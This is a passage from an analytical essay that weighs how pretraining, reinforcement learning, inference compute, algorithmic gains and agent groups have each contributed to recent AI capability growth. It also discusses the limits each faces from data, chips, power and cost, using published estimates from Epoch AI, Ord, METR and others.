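Even if OpenAI's reasoning models shared a base model with GPT-4o, comparing them would not separate the effect of RL from that of inference, because the reasoning models also write much longer chains of thought. The comparison also would not show that post-training drove progress at other developers. SemiAnalysis itself says that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining runs. It estimates that Google probably used less than 5 percent as much compute to post-train Gemini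 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the March 2025 version of that model had the highest score of any model at its release, so a developer could reach the frontier without the large amounts of RL compute disclosed for some other models.

### The acceleration in 2024

A change in the overall rate of progress could show when a new source of gains became important. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the best score on its index from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90 percent acceleration. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out five months later, on 12 September.

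The dating is imprecise, with a 90 percent interval from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The whole interval is before o1-preview's release, which might suggest that something else caused the acceleration, but the method can't represent a sudden jump because it requires the two lines to meet.

Epoch AI's later data give separate trend lines for reasoning models, which gain 14 points a year, and non-reasoning models, which gain 6. In September 2024, the reasoning line was already about 5 points higher. Extended backwards, it meets the other line in about February 2024. If the arrival of reasoning models caused both the jump and the faster growth, a method that joins the lines would still date the change months too early. The April date therefore does not rule out reasoning models as the cause.

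The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. The interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the frontier consists of only 17 models. Two lines fit better than one in 80 to 90 percent of Epoch AI's resampled datasets, depending on the statistical criterion, but Epoch AI did not test them against smooth exponential growth. The distance between scores also depends on how Epoch AI constructs the index (see *General capability*), so a doubling in points gained per year does not mean that usefulness grew twice as fast. Growth in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, sped up by 40 percent in October 2024, much closer to the release of o1-preview than the acceleration in Epoch AI's index.

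Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) tested explanations for recent AI progress on four measures. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the data best on Epoch's capabilities index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. On these measures, reasoning models had a one-off advantage and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, so it may miss much of what developers trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

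This evidence supports a link between reasoning models and faster progress, at least in mathematics and programming, where automatic checking makes RL easier. It does not show how much inference compute, RL and reasoning tokens each contributed, since all three increased within the same few months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's September data also count every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so anything that improved all later models, including better pretraining, adds to the reasoning trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* treats the faster growth in time horizons as a temporary effect of raising RL from a small share of compute. That is plausible, but a trend over time cannot separate the effect of RL from the effects of the other changes.

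### Better algorithms as a rival explanation

Some gains may not come from any axis of scaling. If a developer finds a way to reach the same performance with half the training compute, it can train better models on the same budget. Estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient vary enormously.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 22,000 times in total, or about 2.5 times a year |
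| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | The same period | Under 100 times in total |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | Improvements over an older type of network | 3,360 times in total |
| MIRI | Least training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score | About 60 times a year |

The first estimate draws on hundreds of published models. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which summarizes that research, concludes that algorithms mattered less than compute over the decade. Compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude and algorithmic efficiency by a little over four. If the two multiply, algorithms supplied nearly 40 percent of the combined increase on a logarithmic scale.

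Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9, so combining results from separate experiments can greatly overstate progress.

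Much larger gains appeared when they varied the amount of compute. Compared with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. They then extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, using the growth trend for notable AI models. At those levels, 88 percent of the efficiency gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the rebalancing of model size and training text that followed Hoffmann and colleagues' work on Chinchilla.

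If this is right, the contributions of compute and algorithms are hard to separate for the same reason as those of RL and inference. The transformer would have helped much less at 2012 compute budgets, and larger budgets would have helped much less without it. But the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers many orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that developers followed the older advice on model size before Chinchilla and the newer advice afterwards.

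MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly later developers can match an existing capability with less training compute. It fits a trend for each of several score levels and averages the trends with subjective weights. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter agrees that 3 times a year is too low for this kind of progress but considers the high estimate exaggerated. Later developers may tune their models to the benchmarks, and test questions may leak into training data. Later models are also more likely to have had reasoning training.

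The last point matters most because MIRI's figure therefore includes gains that others attribute to RL. Epoch AI likewise describes reasoning as an algorithmic innovation worth about ten times the pretraining compute, while Ord credits most of the same improvement to inference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists RL with verifiable rewards among changes that are important but hard to express as efficiency. Adding MIRI's estimate to Epoch AI's and Ord's would count reasoning three times.

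Ho and Gundlach's studies cover pretraining up to 2023, so this overlap doesn't affect them. But they also cannot show how much better algorithms contributed to the acceleration that began in 2024.

### Which attributions survive

The firmest result is that RL and longer reasoning together produced a substantial gain. Epoch AI's index includes several reasoning models and close non-reasoning counterparts:

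| Non-reasoning model | Score | Reasoning model | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | About 7 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025 | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 144.8 | About 6 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | About 8 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 129.4 | o1 | 142.7 | About 13 |

The two Qwen models are the closest to a controlled pair because they have the same size and release date. A 6-point difference equals about a year of progress at the earlier, non-reasoning rate. But none of the pairs fully isolates the effect of reasoning. For example, DeepSeek-V3 was trained partly on outputs from an early version of R1, so comparing it with R1 probably understates the benefit of reasoning.

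How to divide this gain depends on the purpose. Ord's figures support the claim that early reasoning models needed many more tokens for most of their improvement in mathematics and science, but not that inference caused most AI progress, because RL made the extra tokens useful and his data end with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The SemiAnalysis claim credibly describes OpenAI's priorities, but "alone" is too strong without knowing the base models, and the claim does not extend to other developers.

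Pretraining also kept contributing. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared base models with the best post-trained models that used the same amount of pretraining compute. The gap varied by task, but the best post-trained scores rose consistently with pretraining compute. Pretraining may not have caused the whole rise, because developers with more compute may also be better at post-training. Still, the result makes it unlikely that post-training has replaced pretraining as a source of gains.

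We have no comparable estimate of how much tool use and groups of agents have contributed to recent progress. Their gains vary too much with the task and the scaffold, and groups often use several times as many tokens as a single agent. To estimate their share, researchers would have to compare old and new models with the same tools and token budget, then repeat the comparison without the tools.

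## How much further each axis can go

A new axis can raise capability quickly because it starts out using little compute. A developer whose total compute grows fivefold a year cannot increase pretraining compute much faster than that for long, but it can increase a small part of its compute a hundredfold without adding much to the total. Once that part takes up a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. Extrapolating from the fast period will then overestimate progress, unless developers find another axis that still uses little compute.

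### Catching up with pretraining

Suppose RL compute starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute and matches it within a year, while pretraining compute grows fivefold. RL compute then grows 500-fold (100 × 5), or 2.7 orders of magnitude. If both grow fivefold a year after that, RL compute rises by only 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 4 points, RL adds 10.8 points in the first year and 2.8 in each later year, a drop of about three quarters.

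Overall progress slows less, because pretraining keeps adding to it at the same rate. If a tenfold increase in pretraining adds 10 points, pretraining contributes 7 points every year, and the total gain drops from 17.8 points in the first year to 9.8 in later years. The first year also requires an unusually large increase in total training compute, from 101 units to 1,000. A developer that can increase the total only fivefold has to hold pretraining to about 250 units. Its progress slows much less, from 13.6 points in the first year to 9.8 afterwards.

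The starting share matters a lot, but outsiders don't know it well. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, puts the RL for DeepSeek-R1 at about 20 percent of the compute used to pretrain its base model, whereas Khatri and colleagues give 3.75 percent for the closely related R1-Zero. The share is below 1 percent for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and below 0.01 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, but both models first learned from solutions generated by other reasoning models, so they probably needed less RL. The table repeats the calculation for each of these shares.

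| RL's starting share of pretraining compute | Growth in RL during the catch-up year | Factors of ten | Later fall in RL's yearly contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50,000 times | 4.7 | 85% |
| 1% | 500 times | 2.7 | 74% |
| 3.75% | 133 times | 2.1 | 67% |
| 20% | 25 times | 1.4 | 50% |

OpenAI trained o3 with ten times the RL compute of o1 and released it four months later. Epoch AI forecast that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match the total compute of the largest training runs within perhaps a year, and then grow only about fourfold a year. R1's RL took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, while the largest training runs had passed 10^26. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months and the largest runs grew fourfold a year, the gap would close in about 11 months.

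The constant return is the weakest assumption here. It overestimates further gains if a run is close to its ceiling, and underestimates them if better pretraining makes the RL curve steeper, as it did in the chess experiments.

### Text, chips and power for pretraining

In a February 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord estimates that the indexed web holds about 30 times as many unused tokens as a GPT-4-level model trains on. If text and parameters grow in proportion, 30 times the text supports 900 times the compute, or roughly 10^28 FLOP. The text's quality is a tighter limit than its quantity. Ord cites court documents as evidence that Meta's Llama 3 team trained on LibGen, a pirate library of copyrighted books, because the team could not reach GPT-4's level without it.

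A shortage of chips may limit scaling before a shortage of text does. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, starts from a leaked estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as good as an A100, so a run 100 times as large would take about 800,000 H100s for the same period. Josh You considers a hundredfold increase every two years unrealistic, because a developer's computing capacity would have to grow tenfold a year. He thinks a hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, though that would still require nearly fivefold annual growth.

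Power use grows with the number of chips. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts including cooling and networking, 800,000 chips need 1.2 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Pretraining works best with the chips in one data centre, so the developer needs most of that power in one place. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, which eases this limit but doesn't remove it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data about pretraining, RL and compute. METR saw no evidence that data, training compute, compute for experiments or a lack of new algorithms would significantly hold back Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this. METR says its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D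 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Pretraining loss has a floor too, and nobody knows where it is. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written in November 2026 by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, measured on OpenAI's own code. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.60, but only about a quarter if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects new capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

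### Checkable tasks and the price of the next tenfold

RL was cheap to scale because it was a small part of training. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* puts the cost of R1's RL at around $1 million, compared with the tens of millions that leading developers often spend on pretraining a model. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that companies were working to raise RL spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Going from $1 million to $1 billion is a 1,000-fold increase, and another increase of that size would bring the cost to $1 trillion.

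Ord works out what each step does to the total cost of training. The table extends his calculation, with pretraining compute fixed at 1.

| Increase in RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

He estimates that a gain as large as the one between two generations of GPT would require a millionfold increase in RL. He bases this on two rough conversions. Earlier studies suggest that multiplying training compute by 100 helps about as much as multiplying inference compute by 1,000, and his reading of OpenAI's charts suggests that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain. By November 2025, he thought, developers had already increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the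 total cost of training. A second millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. He calculates that for a run the size of Grok 4's, this would take five years of the world's electricity.

The conclusion that developers cannot repeat the first increase is sound, even if the conversions contain large errors. The claim about capability is weaker because it assumes that each tenfold increase will keep bringing gains as small as those on a few curves from mathematics contests. Developers can start a new curve with a better base model, a better recipe or new problems.

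Epoch AI warned that developers might not be able to find, write or generate enough varied tasks for reinforcement learning (RL), and that experiments to find out which tasks and rewards work could cost far more than the final run. By one estimate, a thousandfold increase over R1 would require about 6,000 years of human work, although automatic generation may reduce that a lot. More computing power does little to help with work that no program can check. Ord thinks benchmarks are less representative than they used to be because developers concentrate RL on skills that they care about and can check.

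### Price and waiting time at inference

Redwood Research points out that inference can grow only until its cost makes the model no longer worth using. This limit varies by task, since someone may pay $10,000 for a drug candidate but not $1 for a restaurant recommendation.

In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), a June podcast interview, Noam Brown gives an example at the expensive end. An internal OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Other people then steered GPT-5.5, which was already public, to a disproof. Brown guesses that a general scaffold, one that has the model list strategies and explore each, could have found a disproof without such help for between $1,000 and $100,000.

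He also says the cost of such a result falls by a factor of 10 to 100 with each new model, and that OpenAI releases one every two or three months. That can't be a general rate, because even a tenfold drop per release would mean at least a 10,000-fold drop each year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Prices probably fall fastest on problems that the previous model could barely solve.

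Waiting time is harder to reduce with money. According to The Decoder, no model could complete The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack that takes an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Generating that many in sequence at 100 tokens per second would take about three and a half days. Brown says that current models with a reasonable scaffold can keep improving on some benchmarks for weeks.

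He uses this to argue against an overnight intelligence explosion, in which a model improves itself and the better model immediately does the same. If a model reaches its best results only after a long run, each round of improvement takes at least that long. Two-week runs, for instance, would allow at most 26 rounds a year. The argument rules out a jump within days, but it doesn't rule out very rapid progress over a year. Faster chips and models that need fewer tokens would shorten the runs, and parallel agents would help with any work they can divide.

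Some abilities don't improve at all with more thinking time. Brown gives the example of recalling Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, where a week of thought adds nothing, whereas trying combinations will eventually solve a sudoku. Most tasks are in between. Models made the poker algorithms from Brown's doctorate about 1,000 times faster when he asked, but they couldn't come up with a better algorithm than any in the literature, even with a lot of time.

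### Tillman's case for faster advances

Compute extrapolation, in which a model keeps improving when given more compute per task than it used in training, would loosen the limit on inference. Tillman believes it probably brings the most impressive AI capabilities sooner, because a developer could get results from today's model that would otherwise require a later one.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year's new model scores 10 points more than the last, and that each tenfold increase in compute per task adds 5 points within the range used in training. If the gains continued at the same rate beyond that range, using a thousand times the maximum compute used in training would add 15 points, equal to a year and a half of progress. At half that rate, it would add 7.5 points, or nine months of progress, and if the gains stopped at that maximum, it would add nothing.

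This speeds up improvement in the best result anyone can obtain, but not in the service most people use. Tillman's view is therefore compatible with Ord's main objection to inference scaling, which is that the costs explode. It is also compatible with Brown's view, because a model that extrapolates further will also run for longer. Tillman and Ord still disagree about how long this can continue. Tillman expects the ceiling and slope to improve as developers get better at managing context and using several agents, while Ord thinks extra inference gives a model more time without making it more intelligent.

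### Dividing work among more agents

The number of agents a task can use depends on how many parts it can be split into. Amdahl's law limits the speed-up on a task of fixed size, and in experiments by Kim and colleagues, adding agents under a fixed budget stopped improving results at seven agents or fewer. A broad search can be split into more parts, so it can use many more agents.

Groups of agents also started small. OpenAI put 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is four factors of ten more than a single agent. Another four would take 100 million agents. Forethought cites a 2024 estimate by Amodei that the chips used to train a frontier model can run "millions" of copies of it. On that estimate, a single developer could grow a group by another two or three factors of ten before running out of chips, even if the task divided perfectly, and by less if each agent thought for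 longer.

Brown says researchers have already explored groups of agents quite a lot, but he thinks current systems only begin to show what is possible. He adds that this work is hard to do at small scale and probably needs frontier models to reach its full potential. He points out that humans achieved more over the past 50,000 years, without becoming much more intelligent, because billions of people built on one another's knowledge. AI models so far do this only in a very limited way. If they learned to do it, more kinds of work could be divided among agents, but he does not estimate how much more.

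### The forecasts and the results so far

Epoch AI correctly expected much better results as developers scaled RL. It also expected a later slowdown, which is harder to judge because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish how much of their compute goes to RL. xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that its RL compute had matched its pretraining compute by July 2025, which fits the timing Epoch AI predicted.

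Progress did not visibly slow afterwards. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Epoch AI had written in 2025 that better data and algorithms might keep reasoning models improving after growth in compute slowed.

METR's estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If that is right, inference compute is now improving training methods, and a forecast that treats the axes separately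 will leave out this effect.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested another explanation for part of the jump, that Anthropic gave Mythos an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute. METR's finding makes this unlikely to explain the whole trend, though it could still be true of Mythos.

It is too early to test Ord's main forecast. In *The scaling series discussion thread*, from February 2026, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought RL compute could grow about tenfold before matching pretraining and tenfold again after that, since GPT-4.5 had shown that OpenAI could afford a much larger run. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post, similarly forecast that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL took a sizeable share of compute.

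But Ord also expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026, and Anthropic's benchmark evidence suggests the opposite. His premise that pretraining had stalled now looks wrong too. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which agrees with Ord's account of those years, but then fell a long way by GPT-6.2. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a burst of further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, when Ord expects the slowdown.

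Progress may be slowing in ways that users would notice but benchmarks don't show. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on real work inside OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete there with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This supports Ord's remark that benchmark gains have become less representative. It doesn't show that the limit he describes on RL compute is the cause, since real work has always been messier than tests.

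### Costs that move from training to use

If Ord is right, more of the cost of progress also falls on whoever pays to run the models. He estimates that the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train than their base models, but that most of their headline results took about 30 times as much inference. For a company that spends $100 million on training a model and $200 million a year on running it, the extra reinforcement learning would add a one-time cost of $1 million, while using 30 times as much inference on every query would raise the annual running cost to $6 billion.

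The company will therefore reserve that setting for the tasks and customers that justify it. When capability came from pretraining, the developer had already paid for it, and nearly everyone could use the same model. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord compares this to Coca-Cola, which is the same drink for a president and a homeless man. He thinks that era ended when OpenAI introduced a tier that cost ten times as much.

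A new model also reaches fewer people at once if developers scale inference instead of pretraining. If each task uses a hundred times as much inference compute, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many tasks. The first systems that match people at a job might even cost more than the people. Forethought sees this as an advantage because researchers could study such systems, and governments could see them demonstrated, before they spread through the economy.

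Free access to a model's parameters would also be worth less, because anyone who downloads or steals a model that depends on heavy inference still has to pay for the inference. On the other hand, a rich user could get much more capability from a modest model than its training compute suggests. Ord's rule of thumb treats each order of magnitude of extra inference as equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of extra pretraining. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP, but it would still fall below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The rule works only while extra inference keeps helping, and the gains from many methods level off well before a factor of 10,000.

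Developers are best placed to use expensive inference because they own the chips and have the newest models first. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR linked the acceleration at Anthropic to unreleased models. Staff who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, though such estimates are hard to interpret.

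Developers can also use inference to train better models. In one method, they let a model search or reason at length, train a new model to produce the same answers directly, and then repeat the process with the improved model. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero this way, with 25,000 games per round. If the method works as well for general tasks, all users would benefit.

Without that, ordinary users have to wait for prices to fall. A result that costs 1,000 times the normal price today would become affordable in three years if prices fell tenfold each year, and in more than four years if they fell fivefold.
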